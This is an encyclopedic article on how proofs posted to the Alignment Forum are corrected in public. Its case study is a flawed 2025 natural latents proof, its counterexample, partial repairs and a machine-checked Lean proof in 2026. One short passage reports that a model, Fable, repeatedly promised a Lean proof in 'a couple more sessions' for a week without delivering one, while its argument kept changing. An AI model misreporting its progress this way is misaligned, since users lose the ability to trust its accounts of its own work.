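# Open correction of errors in proofs posted on the Alignment Forum

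## How proofs are posted and checked on the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of that work, known as agency theory or agent foundations, is mathematical. Researchers try to define what an agent is, how it models its surroundings and what agents with various goals tend to do, then prove theorems about those definitions. Since 2019, much of this work has first appeared in posts on the forum and its larger sister site, LessWrong. Referees don't check proofs before they appear on either site. Readers, and sometimes the authors, later found errors in several of these proofs. The corrections remain public in comment threads, edited posts and follow-up posts.

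### Two sites, one database

The forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. A beta version opened on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. In a launch statement reproduced there, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". In 2021, the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* reported several hundred contributors, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or four to five comments a post.

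LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is an older and much broader community site about reasoning and decision-making. One team runs both sites on a shared database. Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the forum only if a forum member or an administrator promotes it.

Anyone can open a LessWrong account in under thirty seconds. Moderators review a new user's first post or comment and display the ones they reject in a public section, which the team introduced in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Only members can post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum, and in 2021 there were between 50 and 100 of them. Non-members can submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. The AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is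 how submissions work for non-members* explains that the post is already live on LessWrong, whatever the outcome. A non-member's proof is therefore public more or less at once, and the review determines only whether it also appears on the Alignment Forum.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a researcher who had applied for membership three times without getting an answer complained about the process. The researcher added in the discussion that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had probably been easier than getting a post onto the forum. A site administrator replied that members are more like curators than authors, and that most people with posts on the forum are not members. The administrator said membership was restricted because almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch said they would not take part in an open forum, given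 the poor quality of most open forums.

Members promote what they find relevant and good, and this selection doesn't involve checking proofs. Open commenting on LessWrong probably matters more for catching errors, since a non-member who spots a bad step can report it immediately under the LessWrong copy. The administrator estimated that relevant, high-quality comments usually reach the forum within a day.

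### What happens to a mathematical post

LessWrong asks its users to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this", so an upvote on a proof doesn't necessarily mean that the reader thinks it is correct. A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, which is the sum of the points on everything that user has written. An ordinary vote counts for one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000, according to LessWrong's *Vote strength*. Comments also have separate buttons for agreement and disagreement.

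A high score doesn't mean that many people checked the proof, since many voters upvote a theorem because the question interests them. A post can also keep a high score after its proof fails. An August 2025 post gave a proof about natural latents (a type of hidden variable), and one step later failed, but the post still had 127 points in 2026 in the list of citing posts under *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*.

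Checking happens in the comments, where mistakes stay visible after they are corrected. It is usually informal and starts quickly. In a typical exchange from 2025, a commenter offered a numerical counterexample to a conjecture about natural latents. Another reader objected that one line claimed an independence that did not hold. The commenter agreed, explained that the line was left over from an earlier version, wrote code to recheck the numbers and posted a repaired claim. A further comment pointed out that the repaired claim had overlooked a candidate variable, which weakened that example, but added that stronger ones were easy to find.

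Once a fault is established, the author decides what to do about it. Authors can edit their posts at any time, and they customarily mark a correction with a dated note at the top, a changed title, or struck-out text that remains legible. The post that offered a bounty for the natural latents conjecture has a note from August 2025 in which its authors announced that they had solved the problem themselves. They later struck out the announcement and added "Nope, nevermind." Longer corrections become separate posts. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy reported that they had set out to improve the bound in the August proof, found a fatal flaw in one step after about 20 hours, and spent several more days confirming it. Only bounties pay for scrutiny. An author offers money for a proof and sometimes, as with the natural latents bounty, part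 of that money for a counterexample.

Unlike a journal, the Alignment Forum does not assign referees. A journal editor asks someone with the right expertise to read the whole argument and report back. Nobody on the forum is obliged to read a proof, so a lack of comments is ambiguous. Ten people may have gone through the proof and found nothing wrong, or nobody may have read past the introduction, and a later reader cannot tell which.

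The other is formal retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper and attaches a published notice to it, whether or not the author likes it. Neither site's FAQ describes anything similar for a mathematical error. Moderators can edit posts, but they mostly do so to fix formatting. Authors can delete comments that report their mistakes if they have 50 karma (for a personal blog post) or 2,000 (for a front-page post). They could not do this entirely unseen, because a public log lists deletions, as one reader noted under the LessWrong FAQ. Another reader complained there that late comments get little notice, since most people look only at the top-scoring ones and early comments have had longer to collect votes. Someone who finds an error a year after a proof is posted may do better to write a new post.

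### Why the theorems appear there, and how rigorous they are

Researchers in agency theory have few places to publish besides the Alignment Forum. The editors of a small conference journal for alignment research argued in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that conceptual and mathematically abstract alignment work "still doesn't have a good home in traditional academic journals and conferences". Machine learning conferences favour results that experiments can test. The editors wrote that a forum gives feedback within hours or days, attracts the readers who care most about the question, and lets the author update the text. Their own first attempt at refereeing took more than eight months to produce nine workshop papers, and reviewers often judged work outside their expertise because the editors had assigned reviews at random among the people who submitted.

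*An alignment journal features and policies* (2026), a plan for a full journal, describes online feedback as "extremely uneven" and says it often lacks deep expert review for all but the most popular work. It proposes paying reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper, and matching them to papers carefully enough that someone checks the proofs.

An unchecked proof is a greater risk in this field than in one with laboratories. In physics, measurements will sooner or later expose a wrong derivation, but here an error in a theorem will mostly go unnoticed until a careful reader finds it. Alex Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that he spends his working life reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and that he has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. A reply under the post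 objected that mathematics lends an air of certainty that is unearned until experiments show that the model fits the world. Correcting a proof would not answer that objection, which is about whether correct theorems are useful, but the objection does show how much the field relies on proofs.

Authors tend to aim for a level of rigour between that of a research seminar and that of a journal article. When John Wentworth and David Lorell, who developed natural latents, offered their $500 bounty in April 2025, they wrote that roughly the rigour and assumptions of their own earlier posts would be fine. They would accept a final error two or three times the initial one, but they did not want a result that held only for small errors unless its author could prove that it applied in general. A typical proof of this kind states its definitions exactly, gives the main inequalities, and leaves routine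 steps to the reader.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Several of the theorems are about information and depend on three quantities that Claude Shannon and his successors defined in the mid-twentieth century. A biased coin can illustrate all three.

Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity X is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

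Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.469 bits per flip because its flips are easier to guess, and a good code could record a long run of them at about that rate. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is zero exactly when Y determines X. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "approximately determined" to mean that this conditional entropy is close to zero, and leaves open in a footnote whether that implies any other sense of the phrase.

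KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures the cost of using the wrong distribution. If data come from P and the code suits Q, the expected extra length per observation is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

Suppose someone records the nine-in-ten coin with a code for a fair coin. Each flip takes 1 bit when 0.469 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.531 bits. If the coins are swapped, so that a fair coin is recorded with a code for the nine-in-ten coin, the divergence is 0.737 bits. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, the divergence is infinite, which causes trouble in proofs that try to bound it.

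Mutual information is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose a bag holds the nine-in-ten coin and a second coin that lands heads only one time in ten. You draw one without looking and flip it twice. Each flip alone is equally likely to land heads or tails, so it has 1 bit of entropy. But the two flips agree 82% of the time, so after the first flip the second has only 0.680 bits of entropy left. The mutual information between them is therefore 0.320 bits, which is also the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of the two flips to the distribution they would have if they were independent.

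Conditional mutual information asks the same question when a third variable is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

If the gambler knows which coin came out of the bag, the first flip doesn't help predict the second, so the conditional mutual information between the two flips given the coin is 0. But the conditional mutual information between the coin and the second flip, given the first, is 0.211 bits, because uncertainty about the coin falls from 1 bit to 0.469 after one flip and to 0.258 after two.

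Exact zeros are rare outside such examples. Theorems in this field often require instead that some of these quantities be at most a small number ε. The proof must then track how the error grows from one step to the next, and one wrong inequality is enough to leave the final bound unproven.

### Four kinds of fault

"The proof was wrong" can mean several things, with very different consequences for the theorem.

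An invalid step is a line that does not follow from the lines before it. A proof can contain one and still reach a true conclusion. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, although the same method fails for nearly every other fraction. A claim whose proof has an invalid step is best called a conjecture until someone finds a valid proof.

A single counterexample is enough to show that a claimed theorem is false. For example, two fair coin flips disprove the plausible claim that learning a third variable can never increase the mutual information between two others. The flips are independent, so they share 0 bits of information. If the third variable records whether they match, learning it raises this to 1 bit, because anyone who knows whether the flips match can work out one from the other.

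A theorem is missing a condition if it holds once its author adds an assumption that the statement, or a summary of it, left out. For example, "The KL divergence between two coins is finite" needs the assumption that the second coin can land either way. Strictly speaking, a theorem stated without a condition it needs is false, so whether to call it false or missing a condition is partly a judgement about how much the added assumption weakens it. An assumption that excludes only freak cases weakens the theorem little, but some assumptions may exclude the cases that made it interesting.

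An author overstates a result when the prose around a proof claims more than the proof shows. For example, computer scientists have proved that perfect play in draughts never loses, but their proof does not show that good players never lose. Checking every line of the mathematics will not reveal an overstatement like this, because the mathematics is correct.

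## The natural latents proof of August 2025 and the step that failed

On 22 August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell announced that they had proved a conjecture after working on it for most of four months. About eight weeks later, two readers who were trying to improve one of the proof's bounds found that it relied on a false theorem.

The conjecture is about latents, variables that nobody observes directly but that help explain what people do observe. The temperature of a gas and the bias of a die are examples. Wentworth and Lorell want to know which latents different observers of the same world could translate into each other's terms, even if one observer is a person and the other an AI system.

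### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Take two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ whose probabilities depend on them. Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if each of these quantities is at most ε:

- I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the mediation error
- I(X₂;Λ|X₁), the redundancy error for X₁
- I(X₁;Λ|X₂), the redundancy error for X₂

A small mediation error means that X₁ and X₂ are nearly independent once Λ is known. A small redundancy error for X₁ means that X₂ adds almost no information about Λ once X₁ is known. Wentworth and Lorell usually draw these conditions as diagrams and measure the error as a KL divergence. A commenter on their *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* worked out that the redundancy divergences equal conditional mutual informations, which are easier to handle.

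A deterministic natural latent has the same mediation condition but stricter redundancy conditions, H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε, so either observed variable alone must nearly determine Λ. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, since once X₁ is known, X₂ can't reveal more about Λ than the uncertainty that remains. The converse is false, because adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to a stochastic natural latent gives another stochastic natural latent, which the observations don't determine.

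The bag of two coins described earlier gives a small example, if X₁ and X₂ are two flips of the coin drawn from it. The identity of the coin has a mediation error of 0 and redundancy errors of 0.211 bits, so it is a stochastic natural latent with error 0.211. Its error as a deterministic natural latent is larger, because a single flip leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin. But a constant latent has no entropy, so its only error is the 0.320 bits of mutual information between the flips. The constant is therefore a deterministic natural latent whose error is about one and a half times that of the stochastic one.

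In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) analyzed two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The batches are independent given the exact bias, but neither batch determines the bias to many decimal places. The median of a batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, is much easier to recover, since knowing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. But the median is too coarse to make the batches independent. A deterministic natural latent has to be coarse enough to determine from either batch and fine enough to explain why the batches resemble each other, and it isn't obvious that every system with a good stochastic latent has one.

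### The conjecture and why the authors wanted it

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error of roughly ε. This is easy to show when the error is zero. The values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into matching blocks, the two variables are independent within each block, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. When the error is small but not zero, the blocks are no longer sharply defined, so this argument doesn't work.

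In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof of this conjecture. Their draft paper from that spring used stochastic latents, and in the comments under the second bounty they explained that, as a result, most of its theorems needed an awkward extra assumption about how the two observers' latents were related. Deterministic latents would remove the assumption, but stochastic ones fit realistic models of the world much better, so switching would have meant "assuming our way out of reality" unless the conjecture was true.

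*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented the proof and officially closed the bounty. Its authors wrote that they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. The second bounty had promised an extra $500 to anyone whose solution also settled the first problem, and they edited it to note that the first bounty had been claimed "(By us.)".

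### How the proof worked

The argument had two halves. The first replaced Λ with a new latent Λ′ by resampling, which means looking only at X₂ and drawing a fresh value from the distribution of Λ given X₂:

P(x₁, x₂, Λ′=λ) = P(x₁, x₂) · P(Λ=λ | x₂).

Since Λ′ depends only on X₂, its redundancy error for X₂ is exactly zero. The proof relied on an earlier post to show that the other errors stayed small.

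In the second half, Wentworth and Lorell looked for latents that are Pareto optimal, meaning no other latent does better on one of the three errors without doing worse on another. Starting from Λ′, they moved to a Pareto-optimal latent at least as good and differentiated to find the conditions it must satisfy. These conditions required any two values of the latent that could both occur with the same value of X₂ to give exactly the same distribution over X₁. Wentworth and Lorell could therefore merge such values without increasing any of the errors. After the merging, each value of X₂ was compatible with only one value of the latent, so X₂ determined the latent.

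One reader explained the result to a friend using the example of a bathroom mirror fogging and goose pimples, which both depend on the temperature. An author replied that the merging would leave a latent with roughly two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for temperatures at which it doesn't. Someone then pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples start at about the same temperature as the fog.

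The second half needed one redundancy error to be exactly zero. An author explained in the comments that Pareto optimality alone wasn't enough, because numerical searches without resampling often produced latents that could not be merged in this way. The whole proof therefore depended on the earlier post.

### The resampling theorem

Wentworth and Lorell had published that post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, earlier in August. Its theorem covers only the redundancy errors. If both are at most ε for Λ, and every combination of values has positive probability, then Λ′ has one redundancy error of zero and the other is at most 9ε. The proof has three steps and uses nats.

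The proof begins by shrinking the errors, replacing Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability z and is otherwise blank. Because a blank carries no information about X₁ or X₂, this multiplies every error in the theorem by z, both before and after resampling. If some latent violated the bound, its mostly blank version would violate it too, with arbitrarily small errors. Proving the theorem for tiny errors should therefore be enough.

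Next comes an approximation. KL divergence is awkward in proofs because it isn't a distance. The divergence from A to C can be far larger than the divergences from A to B and from B to C would suggest. But when two distributions P and Q are very similar,

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)².

The sum on the right is the squared Hellinger distance (some textbooks halve it). The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. To justify the approximation, the proof showed that a tiny divergence forces the Hellinger distance to be tiny too. It then assumed that a second-order expansion was accurate because the two distributions were close together.

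The last step bounds the new redundancy error by comparing the distribution of Λ′ given both observations with its distribution given X₁ alone. Wentworth and Lorell split the distance between the two into three parts, from P(Λ|x₂) to P(Λ|x₁,x₂), from there to P(Λ|x₁), and from there to P(Λ′|x₁). The redundancy conditions bound the first two parts. The third is small because it compares two averages, and averaging pairs of distributions can't move them further apart in this sense. If each part is at most √ε in suitable units, the total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring that gives 9ε.

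The authors also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest errors they plotted were about 8ε, just below their proven bound of 9ε. They hoped that a shorter path would lower the proven factor to 4.

### Why the approximation never becomes valid

Jeremy Gillen reported the fault in a mid-October comment on behalf of himself and Alfred Harwood. The shrinking step makes the errors small, but it doesn't make the distributions similar in the way the approximation requires.

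Suppose a latent has one interesting value, with probability z under P and qz under Q, and is otherwise blank. So P = (z, 1−z) and Q = (qz, 1−qz). As z shrinks, both distributions approach (0, 1) and the straight-line distance between them goes to zero. But Q still gives the interesting value q times the probability that P gives it. For small z,

D(P‖Q) ≈ (q − 1 − ln q) z,

while the approximation gives 2(1 − √q)² z. With q = 4 the divergence is about 1.61z and the approximation is 2z. At z = 0.01 the two figures are 0.0166 and 0.0205 nats, and at z = 0.0001 they are 0.000161 and 0.000200. Making z smaller doesn't help, since both figures shrink together.

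For q = 4 the approximation is at least on the high side, which would be harmless in an upper bound. It fails in the dangerous direction when Q makes an event much rarer than P does:

| q | Divergence ÷ z | Approximation ÷ z |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.000001 | 12.8 | 2.00 |

As q goes to 0 the approximation never exceeds 2z, but the divergence grows without bound.

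Gillen made the point with the next term of the expansion. If δ = √Q − √P, then

D(P‖Q) = 2 Σ δ² − (2/3) Σ δ³/√P + …

The failed step relied on P staying fixed while Q approached it, but blanking shrinks P too. With P fixed, the δ³ term would become negligible beside the δ² term as δ shrinks. For the interesting value, however, δ and √P are both proportional to √z, so every term is proportional to z and none becomes negligible.

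Much of the argument survives. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so the theorem's hypotheses make the first two hops short, and the geometry of the third step is sound. The error is at the end, where the proof infers a small KL divergence from a short Hellinger distance. In effect, the post proves that resampling conserves redundancy when the new error is measured in Hellinger distance, but the August proof needed this result for KL divergence.

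### A case that breaks the theorem

The proof fails, and the theorem itself is also false. Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample before they understood what was wrong with the proof. Their counterexample has several parameters and is hard to picture, but a pair of alarms provides a simpler one.

X₁ and X₂ are alarms that each ring on one day in a thousand, and when one rings, the other also rings 99% of the time. Λ is a lamp that lights with probability 1/100 on days when both alarms ring and stays dark otherwise. Both redundancy errors are about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ nats, because someone who has heard one alarm can nearly always guess whether the other rang.

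When the lamp is resampled from the second alarm, the new lamp lights with probability 0.0099 whenever that alarm rings, even if the first is silent. Given only that the first alarm is silent, the new lamp has about one chance in ten million of lighting. Given also that the second is ringing, it has about one in a hundred. This case is very rare, but the two probabilities differ so much that it dominates the average. The redundancy error for the first alarm rises to 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ nats, which is 12.4 times the original error, while the theorem allows at most 9 times. No constant could replace the 9, because the ratio keeps growing as the alarms ring less often. If they agree just as often but ring only one day in a million, the ratio is 19.2, and at one day in a trillion it is 32.9.

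The theorem requires positive probabilities, but the lamp example includes zeros because the lamp never lights unless both alarms ring. Replacing those zeros with small enough positive probabilities barely changes the errors, so the step still fails. The lamp isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, because it explains hardly any of the connection between the alarms. It therefore has a large mediation error and isn't a natural latent.

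### Two teams saw the counterexample and dismissed it

Gillen and Harwood were working on a project with Dovetail, a group that runs research fellowships, and had meant to try for the bounty, but the August proof appeared just before they started. They later said that they studied the proof instead and found the flaw after about 20 hours.

Gillen explained in the thread that they had gone through the proof carefully and felt sure of every step. They wanted numerical evidence that the factor of 9 could be lowered before they tried to lower it, but their code kept producing cases that violated the bound. Gillen was convinced this was a numerical error and spent a full day trying to trace it.

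Rounding error was a reasonable guess. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and the worst cases put nearly all the probability on one outcome and minute amounts on the others. Calculating KL divergences between such distributions involves subtracting almost equal numbers, so rounding can easily produce nonsense. Gillen and Harwood moved to sympy, a Python library that can calculate to as many digits as the user asks for, and the violation was still there. The new redundancy error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original ones. Sympy turned out to have a bug that occasionally lost precision without warning, and they eventually moved to Mathematica.

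One of the authors replied that they had seen numerical counterexamples of the same kind, with almost all the weight on a single outcome, and had also put them down to numerical error. Their post had attributed noise in the plot to the optimiser sometimes failing to find the maximum. Both teams therefore had evidence against the theorem in their own output but trusted the proof more than the program, and only one team went back to check.

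None of the comments from before October mention the approximation. One reader wrote under the resampling post that the shrinking step felt "like magic", which made them "kinda suspicious of it", but that everything else made sense. Shrinking the errors is valid, and the faulty step was among those the reader accepted. An author agreed that the technique felt powerful and described how they had come up with it.

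The comments on the main proof were mostly congratulatory. One reader had found the previous year's results on natural latents disappointing and took this one as evidence that deeper progress was possible. Another called it fantastic and asked how the authors had thought of Pareto optimality. A third said they had read only the recap. In answer to a question, one author mentioned that they had once before wrongly believed they could set a redundancy error to zero without any tradeoff. Nobody who replied took this as a reason to recheck the resampling proof.

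### From doubt to 80% in three updates

After Gillen posted his comment, the authors set aside the day to investigate and reported their findings in numbered updates beneath it. In Update 0 they questioned his diagnosis. They observed that the whole expansion is multiplied by P, so the third-order term does go to zero, and wrote that the flaw wasn't obviously fatal. They were right that the third-order term goes to zero, but the second-order term does so at the same rate, so the third-order term still matters.

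By Update 1 they had run the code, rechecked the mathematics and largely accepted the point. They wrote that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1, which the shrinking construction doesn't provide. In Update 2 they set some of the counterexample's probabilities to around 10⁻⁹⁰, raised another parameter to 20 million, and found that the violation kept growing as that parameter increased. The thread soon had an example in which the ratio went to infinity, so a looser constant could not rescue the theorem. In Update 3 they gave a probability of more than 80% that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory.

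That figure mattered beyond the one proof, because they had used KL divergence to measure error in nearly all their work and now wondered whether it was the wrong measure for latents. Update 4 proposed a different measure, which would judge a latent only by its predictions about the observed variables. Gillen doubted that they needed it. He had spent much of the previous week looking for counterexamples to the main conjecture and had found none. In every case he tried, the best deterministic error was within a factor of two of the best stochastic error. Another objection was that the new measure looked trivial for the redundancy conditions, and the authors agreed that it didn't work for those conditions in that form.

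The main proof now opens with a note that one step was invalid and that the authors could not repair it. They also struck out their claim to the bounty. They were slower to correct the other pages. The edit to the second bounty still describes them as collecting the first. The resampling post, which contains the false theorem, has no warning at the top, so someone who skips the comments is likely to believe the result.

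### The September paper

Between the proof and its refutation, Wentworth and Lorell rewrote their paper, *Natural Latents*. The new version, on the preprint server arXiv, is dated 5 September 2025. They announced it the day before in a LessWrong post of the same name, where they called the earlier version mediocre and explained that the August proof allowed them to use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality".

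None of the paper's theorems depends on the August proof, so none had to be withdrawn. The main theorem concerns two latents over the same observed variables. If the first latent makes those variables independent, and each variable alone determines the second, then the first latent determines the second. The result also holds approximately, with an error equal to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Its proof uses a few general rules for combining diagrams and has no resampling step. The paper neither cites the August post nor mentions stochastic latents.

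Wentworth and Lorell lost their argument that the paper covered everything they cared about. Its guarantee applies to an observer who has a deterministic natural latent. If the conjecture were false, some observers might have a good stochastic latent but no deterministic one nearly as good, and the guarantee would not apply to them. Wentworth and Lorell added an update to the introduction of the forum post, where they had made the claim, saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

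### Partial repairs

The authors' first replacement for the resampling theorem, which they called chainability, came out of the same thread. The idea was to modify the true distribution P so that it satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, then modify the result to satisfy the other. In Update 5 they conjectured that the damage from two such operations in sequence is at most a constant times the sum of the damage from each alone. Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples to the most general version, but Update 7 gives a proof for the two redundancy conditions. The authors reached that proof after some back and forth with a language model.

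Let Q be P with Λ redrawn from X₁, let S be P with Λ redrawn from X₂, and let R be P after both operations, first the one that gives Q and then a redrawing from X₂. Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The left side splits exactly into D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). Averaging P and Q over X₁ in the same way gives S and R, and averaging can't increase a KL divergence, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q). The proof uses no approximations, and the constant is 1.

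It differs from the old theorem, however, because the divergence here starts from P and so weights each event by its original probability. The August proof needed Λ′ to be a good latent in its own right, which means weighting events by how often they happen after resampling. In the alarm example, the lamp never lights under P while the first alarm is silent, so P gives no weight to the event that causes the failure after resampling.

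On 31 October Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, changed the measure of error instead. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions with their midpoint M = (U+V)/2:

JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M).

Neither U nor V can give an event more than twice the probability that M gives it, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, and the extreme ratios that ruined the first proof have only a bounded effect. The square root of the divergence is also a true distance, so Lorell could chain hops as before without any approximation. If Λ has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε₃, all in this measure, then resampling from X₁ gives a latent with one redundancy error of zero, the other at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and a mediation error of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². If the original errors all equal ε, both bounds are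 again 9ε.

This time people tested the result straight away. Lorell ran random cases and an automated search on a system of three binary variables, and found no violations. A commenter who remembered the October episode had a language model write a separate search, which also found none, though the commenter said they had not read the code.

It was harder to settle whether the new theorem was the right one. Lorell called the Jensen-Shannon divergence somewhat ad hoc and wanted a better reason for choosing it than that the proof went through. In the comments, one reader argued that anyone who wishes KL divergence were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool, since it measures how poorly a false distribution describes a true one, and the two have different roles. That reader took no view on whether KL divergence belonged in this theorem. Someone replied that it does suit natural latents,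 because a mind choosing how to model the world would want to keep that error small. On that view, a theorem about Jensen-Shannon divergence is true but answers a slightly different question. It also can't simply be converted back into a theorem about KL divergence, which can be enormous when the Jensen-Shannon divergence is small.

Gillen and Harwood kept the original measure and worked on the conjecture directly. In November, *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* described two deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ has no mediation error, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty about X₁ that remains once X₂ is known. The constant's error is small when the variables are nearly independent, and the copy's is small when they nearly agree. For two fair coin flips that tend to match, both latents have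 an error of half a bit when the flips disagree about 11% of the time.

The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of the error of the better of these two. They tried to prove such a lower bound and couldn't. A commenter then showed that no bound of that form holds in general. The counterexample is two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but the constant and both copies have errors of k bits.

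The strings don't affect the smallest case, in which X₁, X₂ and Λ each have two values. Harwood and Gillen reported in January 2026 that when both outcomes of each observed variable are equally likely, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They called this "almost" a proof. They had shown that no small change could improve their stochastic latent, but hadn't ruled out a quite different one that was better. Searches over other two-valued distributions found no larger ratio. When each variable had three values, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few that they traced to the optimiser getting stuck.

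This is decent evidence for the conjecture in small systems and weaker evidence in large ones, where the same searches get stuck far more often. Harwood and Gillen thought the conjecture was true but had no promising approach to a general proof. They suggested an automated theorem prover might prove it within a year or two. Wentworth and Lorell posted a new proof seven months later.

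## The machine-checked natural latents proof of 2026

On 11 August 2026, almost a year after the first proof, Lorell announced a new one. Language models wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The new proof doesn't repair the resampling argument. The note at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* used to mention only the invalid step, but now also points readers to the new proof.

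### What the theorem states

The new theorem adds the three errors together instead of bounding each one separately. Call the observed variables X and Y. A stochastic latent Λ has the total error

S(Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Y;Λ|X) + I(X;Λ|Y).

For a deterministic latent Γ, whose value is a function of the observations, the total is

D(Γ) = I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

Lorell's theorem is that there is a number C such that, whenever X and Y have finitely many values, some Γ satisfies

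D(Γ) ≤ C · S(Λ) for every latent Λ.

In the version he posted, C is 1771.

The same C has to work for every distribution, however many values X and Y have. If C could change with the distribution, the result would be almost trivial. When a distribution's smallest stochastic total is above zero, C can be the ratio of its smallest deterministic total to that stochastic total. When the smallest stochastic total is zero, the argument about matching blocks gives a deterministic latent that also has zero error. A universal C also rules out a series of systems in which the ratio grows without bound, as it did for the resampling theorem when the alarms rang less and less often.

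The original conjecture follows, but with a large factor. If each of a stochastic latent's errors is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so each error of the deterministic latent is at most 3 × 1,771ε, or 5,313ε. The bounty was for a factor of about two or three. In Lorell's numerical tests, the best possible C appeared to be near 2, and the value 1.838 came up repeatedly. Harwood and Gillen had found a ratio of about 1.82.

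A constant of 1771 makes the theorem uninformative unless the errors are tiny. For two fair coin flips, either a constant latent or a copy of one flip always has a total error of half a bit or less, so the theorem adds something only if a stochastic latent has a total error below 0.00028 bits. But it does settle the question of principle. Wentworth and Lorell had to retract their claim that their September 2025 paper lost no generality by using deterministic latents. They can now make that claim again, as long as they allow for the constant.

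### A month of work with language models

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of getting language models to state the conjecture in Lean and prove it. He published the Lean files without a prose version of the proof, which he considered unfit for "even impolite human company". He said he hadn't gone over the proof's internals very carefully, and called this both a drawback and a selling point of working in Lean.

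A commenter had tried much the same thing with Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic. About two weeks of prompting produced a claimed proof of a similar result, also with a large constant. The commenter didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version. Fable's replies repeatedly estimated that this would take a couple more sessions, and after a week the commenter gave up. By then Fable had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the commenter couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid.

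Fable's proof may have been close to correct, but without a finished Lean file, the commenter would have had to read a long and frequently changing argument to find out. Lorell, by contrast, could accept a proof he hadn't read.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both code. A person or a model can find the proof by any method, including trial and error. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step is valid. An author who can't prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. Anyone auditing a Lean proof therefore looks for leftover sorries and for added axioms, which can assume what the author was supposed to prove.

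Lean would have rejected the 2025 proof at the step that used an approximation. To replace one quantity with a roughly equal one in Lean, you have to state and prove an inequality with an explicit limit on the error. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't have proved the inequality they needed, because it was false.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. Another swaps "for every" and "there exists", so it means only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

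The trivial version is more dangerous than the false one because it has a valid proof, which Lean will accept. Nobody can prove the false version without a bug or a bad axiom, so someone will probably notice the mistake when the proof fails. Lorell's theorem could have become trivial if the Lean statement had let C depend on the distribution.

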